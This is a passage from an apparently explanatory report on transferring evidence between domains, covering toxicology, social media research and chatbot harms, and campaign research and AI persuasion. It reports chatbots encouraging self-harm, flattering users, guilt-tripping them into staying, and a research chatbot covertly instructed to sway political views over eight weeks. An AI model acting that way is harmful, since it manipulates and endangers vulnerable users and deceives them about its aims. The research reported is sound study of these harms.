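Toxicologists seldom expect an animal result to apply to people unchanged. Since the 1950s, regulators have conventionally divided the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals by 100. One factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and the other allows for some people being more sensitive than others. If 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight did rats no harm, the limit for people would be 0.5 milligrams per kilogram.

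The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which administers the European Union's main chemicals law, splits the first factor in two. For rats, its guidance uses 4 for differences in body size and metabolic rate and 2.5 for remaining differences, which multiply to ten. It applies another factor if the animals were exposed for a shorter time than people would be. These defaults are partly a policy choice about how cautious to be, so the factor of ten is not a measurement of how much rats and people differ.

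Olson and colleagues (2000), in *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals*, checked how often animal tests had warned of harm to people. They collected data from 12 companies on 150 drugs that had all been toxic in people, and looked back at the animal results. Rodents had shown 43% of the human toxicities, and other animals, mainly dogs and monkeys, had shown 63%. Together they had shown 71%. Adding a species can raise this figure but cannot lower it, because a toxicity counts as predicted if any species shows it. Because every drug in the sample had harmed people, the study cannot show how often animal tests raise a false alarm about a harmless drug.

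In read-across, toxicologists predict an untested chemical's properties from tests on similar ones. The EU's rules allow this when the chemicals' structures are similar enough that their properties are likely to be alike or to follow a regular pattern. The similarity may be a shared chemical group, common breakdown products, or a steady change in potency across a family of chemicals. The borrowed result must also be good enough for the regulatory decision, cover the main things the missing test would have measured, and come from an exposure about as long as that test's or longer. Companies must document all of this. Structural similarity alone is not enough for the European Chemicals Agency, which also asks for an explanation of why it should lead to the same toxic effect.

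Luechtefeld and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning of Toxicological Big Data*, automated a simple form of read-across and compared its predictions with existing test results. Their score averaged the share of hazardous chemicals it identified and the share of harmless ones it correctly classed as harmless, so guessing would score 50%. Simple read-across scored 70% to 80% across nine kinds of hazard, with some restrictions on which chemicals they included. When laboratories repeated the same animal test on the same chemical, the results agreed 78% to 96% of the time. This agreement rate is not the same measure as the read-across score, but it suggests that some of read-across's apparent errors come from the tests used to judge it.

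### Whether similarity reduced the errors

Geographical similarity made simple benefit transfers more accurate, but it seems to matter less in development economics. In Vivalt's regressions, effects were about the same size in most regions but larger in the Middle East and North Africa. Similarity of population also has a mixed record. Adjusting for measured differences between countries did not help in the European health study. But in a test by Brouwer and colleagues on water conservation in Greece, Italy, Spain and Australia, described by the OECD, pooling several countries and adjusting for social and economic differences reduced the error considerably. Unmeasured differences in taste still caused errors.

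The evidence that a shared mechanism helps is better, though indirect. Vivalt suggests that health programmes and those offering incentives may generalise better than others. One plausible reason, which her data do not test directly, is that they act through few steps. A bed net stops mosquitoes from biting in much the same way everywhere, as long as people sleep under it. A small loan raises income only if the borrower finds a good use for it and local customers have money to spend. ECHA's requirement that each prediction have a reason behind it is based on a similar idea.

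General advice to borrow from similar cases is hard to apply. Boyle and colleagues found no agreement among economists about what makes two sites similar, though nearly all of them recommend similarity. The difference that mattered is easy to identify once the local result is known. Combining evidence from several sources is easier to do, and Kaul and colleagues found that it tended to reduce errors.

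### Which way the errors leaned

In both branches of economics, borrowed estimates seem to be too high more often than too low. An Inter-American Development Bank blog post states that benefit transfers overestimate benefits more often than they underestimate them, but it gives no figure. The evidence from programmes is firmer. Vivalt found smaller effects when governments ran a programme than when academics or charities did, even after controlling for sample size. An official who borrows a result from a charity's pilot should therefore expect a smaller effect from a national scheme.

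Selective publication adds error in the same direction, and Rosenberger and Stanley (2006), in *Measurement, generalization, and publication*, list it as one of three sources of error in benefit transfer. DellaVigna and Linos, whose 2022 results Collins quotes, measured how large the effect can be for "nudges", small changes in how people are presented with a choice. In academic journals, the average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two American units that run nudges for government, the average was 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Much of the apparent failure to transfer was therefore an error in the source estimate, which would have been too high even in its original setting.

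Animal evidence can understate or overstate the danger to people. Tests in mice would have made aflatoxin, the mould poison discussed in the previous section, look safer than it is. Limonene, a compound in citrus peel, causes kidney tumours in male rats through a protein that people lack, so the rat results overstated the danger. Regulators deliberately choose safety factors that err towards strictness, because they consider it worse to miss a danger than to be too strict.

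Someone assessing AI risk therefore has reason to shrink a striking published effect before using it, wherever it came from. But these results don't supply a standard correction for estimates of harm. Overestimating a programme's benefit is a different error from overestimating a technology's danger, and researchers and publishers may have different incentives in each case.

### Why errors between harm domains may be larger

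All these transfers stay within one field. A benefit transfer may apply an estimate to a different river and different people, but it still estimates what a household would pay for an environmental improvement. A transfer between harm domains usually changes the outcome too, and each additional difference is another possible source of error. The errors could cancel, but an analyst has no grounds for assuming they will.

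The published tests may also understate the errors that occur in ordinary practice. A borrowed estimate can be checked only where someone has measured the target, and researchers usually compare sites or programmes they already consider similar. Analysts who borrow across harm domains usually have no such measurement and may have few source studies to choose from.

The claim that errors are larger between harm domains is still an inference. Nobody has assembled a set of such transfers comparable to the 1,071 benefit transfers, so there is no median to compare with 39%. How different two fields sound is also a poor guide to how differently their causes work. Tests on rats can predict a person's response to a particular poison well, despite the difference in species, while the results of one microfinance scheme may not predict those of the next.

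An analyst should not put a margin of 39% around a borrowed AI estimate either, because that margin also comes from another domain. In Vivalt's results, the median prediction missed by more than the whole average effect, even though the programme and the outcome stayed the same. A range for a harm in a new domain should therefore probably be at least that wide, and may have to include no effect, unless the analyst can show that the mechanism is unusually stable, as it seems to be for bed nets.

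## Do findings about social media predict the effects of chatbots?

About half of American adults and 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, and 14% of adults use them for companionship or emotional support. These survey figures appear in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which studies bills for the state's legislature. The report finds little evidence so far on whether chatbots cause the emotional harms that some users have suffered. Social media is older and thousands of studies have examined it, so legislators and campaigners often apply those findings to chatbots. But researchers disagree about how much harm social media does, so conclusions about chatbots drawn from those studies are open to the same dispute.

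### The dispute over social media

In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published an analysis of surveys of more than 300,000 teenagers and parents in Britain and the United States. Technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing* (2019). That is a correlation of about 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Regularly eating potatoes had a similar association with well-being, while the association for being bullied was 4.3 times as strong as for technology use. Orben and Przybylski counted more than 600 million defensible ways to analyse their three datasets. After running a large sample of these, they found that a researcher could pick analyses showing harm, benefit or no effect.

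The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Teens and Tech* reports that Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge, psychologists who think social media has done serious damage, praised the paper but objected that it did not separate digital technology in general from their main worry, heavy social media use among teenage girls. In *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020) criticised another paper by Orben and Przybylski in more detail. That paper combined social media with television and phone calls, and girls with boys. It used straight-line correlations, although light users often do better than both heavy users and non-users. It also adjusted for factors such as parents' distress, which a child's heavy screen use might cause. In the British data that Twenge and colleagues graphed, heavy users of social media were twice as likely as light users to be depressed.

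Both descriptions can fit the same data. Suppose 10% of teenagers are heavy users, and 10% of heavy users are depressed, compared with 5% of other teenagers. Heavy users are then twice as likely to be depressed, but heavy use accounts for only about 0.4% of the variation in who is depressed, because 90% of heavy users are not depressed and most of the teenagers who are depressed belong to the other group.

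The choice of outcome also matters. A 2022 meta-analysis of 226 studies found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and a broad measure of well-being, but it also found correlations of 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety, as Haidt and Rausch (2026) point out in *Social media is harming adolescents*. Critics call this mixing of outcomes, ages and technologies "blending". Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) reject that criticism of a later paper of theirs, saying they did not pool their results across years.

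Correlations also don't show what causes what. In *The great rewiring*, a review in *Nature* of Haidt's book, Odgers (2024) argued that young people with existing mental-health problems use social media more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited do not show this, and that heavier use predicted later depression in several large cohorts. Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski (2019) followed the same adolescents over time in *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction* and found effects in both directions that were "small at best". The wider trend is disputed too. In the *Executive summary* of the 2026 World Happiness Report, Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) ask why young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults' in parts of the world where social media is just as common.

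### Experiments that took people off social media

Researchers have also run randomised trials in which people give up a platform. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran the largest, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. Before the 2020 US election, they recruited 19,857 adult Facebook users and 15,585 adult Instagram users. They paid a randomly chosen 27% to leave their platform for six weeks and the rest to leave for only the first week. Participants then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

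People who left Facebook for longer scored 0.060 standard deviations better than the comparison group. That gain would move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 52nd. The gain from leaving Instagram was 0.041, which was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. For comparison, they cite an average gain of 0.27 from psychological interventions.

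Smaller trials have tended to find larger effects. Haidt and Rausch cite a meta-analysis of 32 trials, with 5,544 participants, in which cutting down on social media reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28, and improved well-being by 0.22. An earlier meta-analysis by Chris Ferguson put the average benefit at 0.088, with a confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.197, and he concluded that the experiments undermined the case for harm. Haidt and Rausch object that he included studies of very short breaks, which may measure withdrawal, and some studies that did not test a reduction. When other researchers reanalysed his data, they found that breaks of less than a week made people feel worse by 0.175 and longer ones made them feel better by 0.156.

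Several things could explain why the largest trial found a much smaller effect than the small ones did on average. Its comparison group had also taken a week off. Small trials with unimpressive results may have gone unpublished, as happened with nudges. And participants spent most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, on other phone apps. The trial therefore mainly compared these platforms with other apps, and it may be weak evidence about the effect of putting the phone away.

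Two of the trial's other results are reasons for caution in applying its figures to chatbots. In exploratory analyses, the benefit of leaving Facebook came from people over 35 and the benefit of leaving Instagram from women under 25, so the effect seems to have differed by group even between platforms owned by the same company. Allcott and colleagues also analysed their data with the usual non-experimental methods and got answers that were wrong in unpredictable directions. If that is generally true, an analyst cannot correct a correlation from social media research by applying a standard discount.

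Expert summaries of the evidence also disagree. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health. The reports cited similar kinds of research but reached different conclusions, and less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

### What studies of chatbots have found

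In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues), which reports a four-week trial with 981 participants. They randomly assigned each participant to use a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to hold personal conversations, non-personal ones or whatever kind they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

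The voice versions at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence. The clearest pattern was that, in every condition, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

That pattern looks like the one for social media, and the evidence for it has the same weakness. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to talk. Heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have talked more, which is Odgers's argument about social media. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not measure whether using one made people better or worse off.

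In a more recent trial, which JCOTS describes, researchers assigned a representative sample of 3,000 people to different groups. People whose chatbot affirmed them uncritically found later conversations with humans more effortful and were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. Because the researchers controlled how the chatbot behaved, the trial is better evidence of causation than the correlation with heavy use, although it concerns satisfaction with other people, not depression or self-harm.

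Some studies have found benefits. JCOTS reports decreases in loneliness, depression and anxiety, mostly in small samples over days or weeks. In one study of chatbots designed to treat mental health conditions, symptoms of depression and anxiety improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible by three months. In a survey of American teenagers, nearly 40% of those who used AI companions said they had applied social skills practised with the AI in real life. About a third said they had felt uncomfortable with something it said or did. These are self-reports, like much of the evidence of harm.

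Longer studies have mostly been qualitative. In one that lasted six months, participants often began with practical tasks and drifted into more intimate conversation, and some became dependent or isolated. Another examined 318 Reddit posts by self-identified teenagers who used Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Many described obsessive use, lost sleep and withdrawal symptoms. People with a problem are more likely to post about it, so this study shows what dependence on a chatbot can look like but not how common it is.

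### Comparing the mechanisms

Because the direct evidence is so limited, the table compares seven ways social media might harm people by whether each could also operate in a chatbot.

| Mechanism | On social media | In chatbots | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social comparison | Users see other people's bodies, friends and successes | The user sees no peers | Missing |
| Peer contact | Friends, bullies and strangers can reach the user | The user talks to a program | Missing |
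| Feeds ranked for engagement | Software selects an endless supply of posts | The chatbot usually waits for a prompt, but may try to prolong the conversation | Shared in part |
| Private one-to-one talk | Takes place between people | The product is the other party | Only in chatbots |
| Agreement with the user | Comes from other users | The model itself produces it | Only in chatbots |
| Emotional dependence | Mostly on a habit and on contact with others | Also on an apparent personality | Shared in part |
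| Replies to a user in crisis | Come from other users, while the platform selects posts | The chatbot writes the reply | Only in chatbots |

Social comparison may cause a substantial part of the harm from social media. In internal research by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, one in three teenage girls said Instagram had made their body image issues worse, though 22% said it had improved their body image. In a 2020 Meta experiment, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less social comparison, depression, anxiety and loneliness. An estimate of harm based on Instagram would include the effects of social comparison, so it may not apply to chatbots, which don't show users their classmates' posts.

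Chatbots also lack the dangers that come from other people. In a survey by Instagram, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous week. Chatbots can produce sexual material themselves, but how often they do so is unrelated to how often strangers approach teenagers on Instagram. Chatbots don't provide the benefits of contact with other people either. In a Pew Research Center survey, 74% of American teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to what was happening in their friends' lives.

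Social media can also trap people as a group. American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month, but said they would pay to be rid of it if most others on their campus also left. Haidt and Rausch infer that trials in which individuals quit on their own could understate the harm. This argument is weak for chatbots, because someone who stops using one does not lose touch with friends, at least while most people's social lives don't depend on chatbots.

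*Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* suggests that heavy use of digital media may displace time with other people. Chatbots could do the same, but their effect depends on whether they replace time with friends or time on another app, such as Instagram. The trial by Allcott and colleagues shows that people move easily from one app to another.

Engagement is a harder case. Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, noted that social media platforms keep serving content for as long as the user stays, whereas a chatbot usually gives one answer to each prompt. Most social media companies rely on advertising, while prominent AI companies had until then leaned towards free versions with paid upgrades. A company that charges a fixed subscription earns nothing extra from a longer conversation, though an attached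 customer may be less likely to cancel. According to JCOTS, some chatbots are designed to keep users talking by ending replies with a teaser or expressing sadness when the user wants to leave. So some chatbots share the design that worries critics of social media, but companies differ in how much incentive they have to use it, and nobody has yet measured how much harm the extra time does.

The remaining mechanisms depend more on the chatbot's part in the conversation. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' replies, which can reward agreement over accuracy. On social media, approval comes from other people, who may withhold it. Users can also become attached to a chatbot's particular personality, and some have grieved when an update changed it. Parents are less likely to notice any of this because the conversation is private, as the law professor Gaia Bernstein points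 out in an essay discussed below.

In a 2025 study, researchers tested how 25 chatbots reply to users in crisis by messaging them while posing as adolescents in an emergency, such as suicidal thoughts or a sexual assault. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, but those marketed as companions did so 22.2% of the time. Studies of Facebook or Instagram could not have produced either figure. The gap also suggests that findings about one kind of chatbot do not always apply to another.

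### Why an average says little about rare, severe harm

The average effect of social media or chatbots can look reassuring even if a few users are severely harmed. Suppose that a chatbot makes most of its users slightly happier but drives one in 10,000 into a severe crisis. Even if each crisis lowered a person's well-being by three standard deviations, the crises would lower the average by only 0.0003 standard deviations. A trial with 981 participants would have a 91% chance of including no one who has such a crisis, and researchers would need about 30,000 participants for a 95% chance of including at least one. With ten million users, the chatbot would cause 1,000 crises.

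Haidt and Rausch estimate a severe outcome from an average. Their well-being scale has a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, and a score below 41 suggests clinical depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7% of people fall below that line. If everyone's score rises by 0.22 standard deviations, the share drops to about 5%, so Haidt and Rausch conclude that a two-week reduction in social media use could plausibly cut clinical depression among young adults by roughly a third. With the 0.06 that Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook, the same method gives a cut of about 11%. Both estimates assume everyone improves by the same amount. If the people nearest the line improve less than others, or get worse, we can't tell from the average how many will cross it.

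Case reports have the opposite problem. They show that severe outcomes occur but not how often chatbots cause them. The *New York Times* has documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots, and OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits by November 2025. Chatbots have so many users that some would have had a crisis anyway, so estimating the chatbots' contribution requires knowing how many crises to expect without them.

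Conversation logs can show what chatbots said to users, which case counts cannot. JCOTS describes a 2026 study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that chatbot use had seriously harmed them. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. These rates cannot be applied to ordinary users, because the researchers chose people who reported harm. But the logs show that chatbots sometimes give dangerous replies to real people in distress, and developers can correct this fault without knowing how often it occurs.

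People who doubt that social media has large average effects can still support action on severe harm. A researcher whose 2019 review found only a small negative correlation later advised the British government, with colleagues, that extreme harm to some children warranted a policy response. Haidt and Rausch count direct harms such as sexual extortion separately from depression and anxiety, and say they know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents experience such direct harms each year.

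### The argument over policy

By August 2026, legislators in 34 American states had proposed around 100 chatbot bills that year, and 16 had become law. Many of the bills borrow from social media policy, and supporters and critics disagree about whether they should.

In *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media*, an essay for Haidt and Rausch's newsletter After Babel, Bernstein argues that governments can change a technology most easily before companies and users depend on it, and that they missed that chance with social media. She proposes reusing five kinds of law for AI companions: duties to protect users' interests, limits on addictive features, risk assessments, minimum ages and tools for parents. She accepts that acting early may sacrifice undiscovered benefits, but thinks waiting more often harms society.

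*Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made with Social Media*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, also calls for early regulation, but for different reasons. It attributes the damage done by social media to advertising, surveillance, viral content, monopoly and the difficulty of leaving a platform, and predicts that AI will share all five. For example, a chatbot that remembers years of conversation would be hard to replace. The essay contains little about depression or anxiety, and its case for antitrust enforcement would still hold if social media had no average effect on mood.

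The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argues that legislators are copying measures that did not work the first time. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) opposes bans for minors and mandatory time limits, saying that children evade them. It also opposes reliance on warning labels, saying that most users ignore them, and age checks for all users, saying that they threaten adults' privacy. It rejects comparisons with tobacco on the grounds that all cigarettes contain the same dangerous compounds, while chatbots differ from one another. It also considers "addiction" an inaccurate term for chatbot use.

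But ITIF also draws on social media. To argue that complaints about flattering chatbots have no merit, it points out that many Instagram and Facebook users preferred a personalised feed when Meta offered them a chronological one. It also cites a study in which users preferred flattering models even when the models gave bad advice. But a feature's popularity doesn't show that it is safe, and the study's finding is close to what critics of these products fear.

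One of ITIF's proposed remedies is better parental controls, but JCOTS reports that research and journalism have repeatedly found that these tools don't work as intended on social media. Bernstein expects parental controls alone to be even less effective for chatbots, because conversations are private.

JCOTS draws three lessons from social media, none of which requires knowing how large its effects are. Companies' voluntary commitments have been largely ineffective, scientific evidence has arrived too slowly to guide policy on its own, and a lack of public data has delayed action. Although the causal evidence is thin, JCOTS recommends legislation that includes reporting of harmful incidents and a review of the law's effects after a year. The first lesson may be less reliable for chatbots than the other two, because Character.AI banned open-ended chats for minors in 2025, a stronger step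 than a reminder to take a break. But outsiders still have little information on how well the companies' safeguards work, which supports JCOTS's case for disclosure.

A remedy borrowed from social media can also fail because chatbots work differently. Wu (2026), in *Governing AI Companionship*, finds that notice-and-takedown, in which a platform removes harmful content after a complaint, could apply to AI companions, though enforcement technology limits its usefulness. It could remove a harmful character that a user has published, but it seems much less useful against a harmful reply, because the model writes each reply anew for one person, who has already read it by the time anyone complains.

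All sides (ITIF, Bernstein and JCOTS) support requiring chatbot companies to address users' suicidal thoughts, and California's law requires operators of companion chatbots to refer such users to crisis services. Such rules are based on something chatbots have demonstrably done, so their supporters do not need to settle how Instagram affects the average teenager.

ITIF and JCOTS disagree about which products the rules should cover. ITIF wants to separate companion chatbots from general-purpose ones, which it thinks carry a much lower risk of emotional dependence. JCOTS wants to cover both, because people seek companionship from both. In a survey by the UK's AI Security Institute, only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship. The crisis test results give some support to stricter rules for companion products, but a law that covered only those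 products would miss most of the use that worries legislators.

### How the courts have treated the two products

Plaintiffs have won large cases against social media companies. New Mexico won a $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms, and Meta and YouTube were found liable for addictive design in a California case. Some suits against chatbot companies make similar arguments. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that it used deceptive and addictive design to hook minors. Other suits concern conduct with no close parallel on social media. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI because one of its chatbots had presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry".

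Judges have had few chances to compare chatbots with social media directly. In an early ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about Character.AI's design to proceed in a suit brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after using the app. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. Claims against social media companies also often focus on design, partly because American law generally shields platforms from liability for what users post. That shield may not apply to chatbot companies, because their own models generate the replies. Wu concludes that this will remain uncertain until there are binding decisions or enforcement actions.

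The verdicts against Meta and YouTube do not show that chatbots are harmful. A court decides what a particular company did and whether it broke the law, and the evidence against Meta included documents about its own products. Plaintiffs suing chatbot companies can reuse the legal argument, and they know from these cases that internal research may exist and that a lawsuit can force a company to hand it over.

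### Which claims carried over

Heavy users of chatbots tend to be worse off, as do heavy users of social media, but this correlation doesn't establish that chatbot use harms them. Unhappy people may spend more time on both, which would bias both sets of findings in the same way. The correlation is a good reason to study heavy users first, but it can't reliably tell us how an extra hour of use affects them.

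The effect sizes found for social media cannot be applied to chatbots. The figures from 0.04 to 0.28 measure what happens when people leave a platform or use it less, and part of that effect probably comes from comparison and contact with other people. An analyst cannot adjust these figures to estimate the effect of chatbots, because there is no comparable trial of giving up chatbots and so even the direction of the adjustment is unknown. Chatbots have also reduced loneliness in the short term, so it is unsafe to assume that their average effect is harmful.

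The lessons about companies apply better to chatbots, since a firm can have reasons to disclose too little whether it runs a feed or a chatbot. But lawsuits, conversation logs and tests of chatbots revealed the danger that is now most widely agreed on, harmful replies to someone in crisis. An analyst who relied on social media research would have been looking for other dangers.

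## Do findings about campaigns and disinformation predict how AI persuades?

In direct conversation, chatbots change minds much more than earlier research on political campaigns would suggest. But nobody has shown that a deepfake (realistic AI-generated video, audio or images of events that never happened) changed the result of a national election. An analyst could have used the campaign research and studies of online disinformation to forecast either that AI would barely move voters or that AI fakes would swing elections, and both forecasts would have been partly wrong.

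### What campaigning and disinformation did to votes

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. In such experiments, a campaign writes to, phones or visits a randomly chosen group of voters, and researchers compare their choices with those of voters the campaign did not contact. The average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Their best guess for television and online advertising was also zero, based on less evidence.

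They think party labels explain much of this. Most voters can follow their party without knowing much else about the candidates, and by election day they have already heard the arguments they care to remember. Campaign contact did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where there is no party label to follow. It also worked many months before a general election, but the effect faded before anyone voted. Kalla and Broockman's *What Campaigns Need to Know* (2017) describes another exception. Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. In one state, targeting those voters gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition would have.

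Research on disinformation in the 2016 US election produced similar results. In 2023 Gregory Eady and colleagues published a study of how exposed about 1,500 American Twitter users were to accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Only 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and the most exposed tended to be strong Republicans already. The study was not an experiment and covered one platform, so it could have missed a small effect.

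An analyst who took these results at face value would expect AI to have little effect on how people vote. If a trained canvasser on the doorstep cannot change someone's vote, a chatbot has no obvious way to do better, because party loyalty does not depend on who is talking. This analyst assumes that an AI's message works like a campaign's. Another analyst could attribute the same results to crude messages that reached too few of the right people, and expect AI to matter more because it makes convincing fakes cheap to produce and a small shift can decide a close race. This second analyst assumes that people will see the fakes, believe them and vote differently as a result.

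### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

The second view was common before 2024, when dozens of countries held national elections. In January of that year, the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI. The same month, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

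That December the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes collected by *WIRED* and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They judged that someone could have made content similar to the deceptive ones without AI at modest cost. Paid AI-generated ads were also rare in 2024. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, relays an estimate that 2026 spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which puts 2024 spending at no more than about $62,000.

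These counts suggest that deceptive campaigners had less use for deepfakes than many people expected, perhaps because they already had cheap ways to deceive. But nobody can count fakes that spread only in private messages, and the counts don't show how the fakes affected votes.

### Conversations with a chatbot

The forecast that AI would barely persuade anyone was less accurate. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes American trials by Hause Lin's team in which a chatbot argued for a presidential candidate for about six minutes. Support moved by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, considerably more than strategists usually see from video advertisements. Even people with strong party identities moved, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that arguments don't matter once voters know a candidate's party. However, many people can warm slightly to a candidate and still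 vote for the other one, so a four-point shift in support does not mean that four in a hundred votes would change.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

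The human persuaders were debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. The table gives the average shift in agreement compared with the control group.

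| Persuader | Shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and the average number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

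In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. So the AI's advantage extended to behaviour, although little money was at stake.

The canvassers' score in the table helps explain why the campaign research was such a poor guide. They moved opinions by 6.9 points, while Kalla and Broockman found that contact from campaigners, including visits from canvassers, had no effect on votes. Professional humans in the same setting therefore achieved slightly more than half of the AI's 13 points. Unlike in an election, the researchers paid people to have the conversation, the subject was a policy instead of a candidate, and opinions were measured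 straight afterwards. An analyst who had studied the exceptions as well as the average would have expected some persuasion here, because a policy question resembles a ballot measure, which was one of the exceptions.

The campaign research was a better guide to how long persuasion lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

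### Covert and open persuasion of the same people

All of these experiments arranged the persuasive conversation in advance. Many fear that an AI company could secretly instruct a popular chatbot to favour one side while people use it for other things. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this directly and compared it with an open attempt to persuade people from the same sample on the same issue.

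The researchers built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these two had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

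Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. Eight weeks of covert argument still moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.069. An effect of that size would take someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 51st. The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much, which would take the same person to about the 64th percentile.

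They also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot proposal. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by 1. The interval for the covert figure ran from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert campaign might have had no effect on this measure.

The difference was so large partly because many users never encountered the argument. After five weeks, the chatbot had raised basic income with only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to the platform, and the share rose to 60% by the end. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

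The secret instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is roughly double the overall effect of 0.034, but still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

The rest of the gap must have another cause, most likely that a passing remark is a weak argument. Covert conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but did not change their minds more. Delay may also have contributed, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people who had an opening for the subject in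 the last day before the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14, although this comparison was not randomised.

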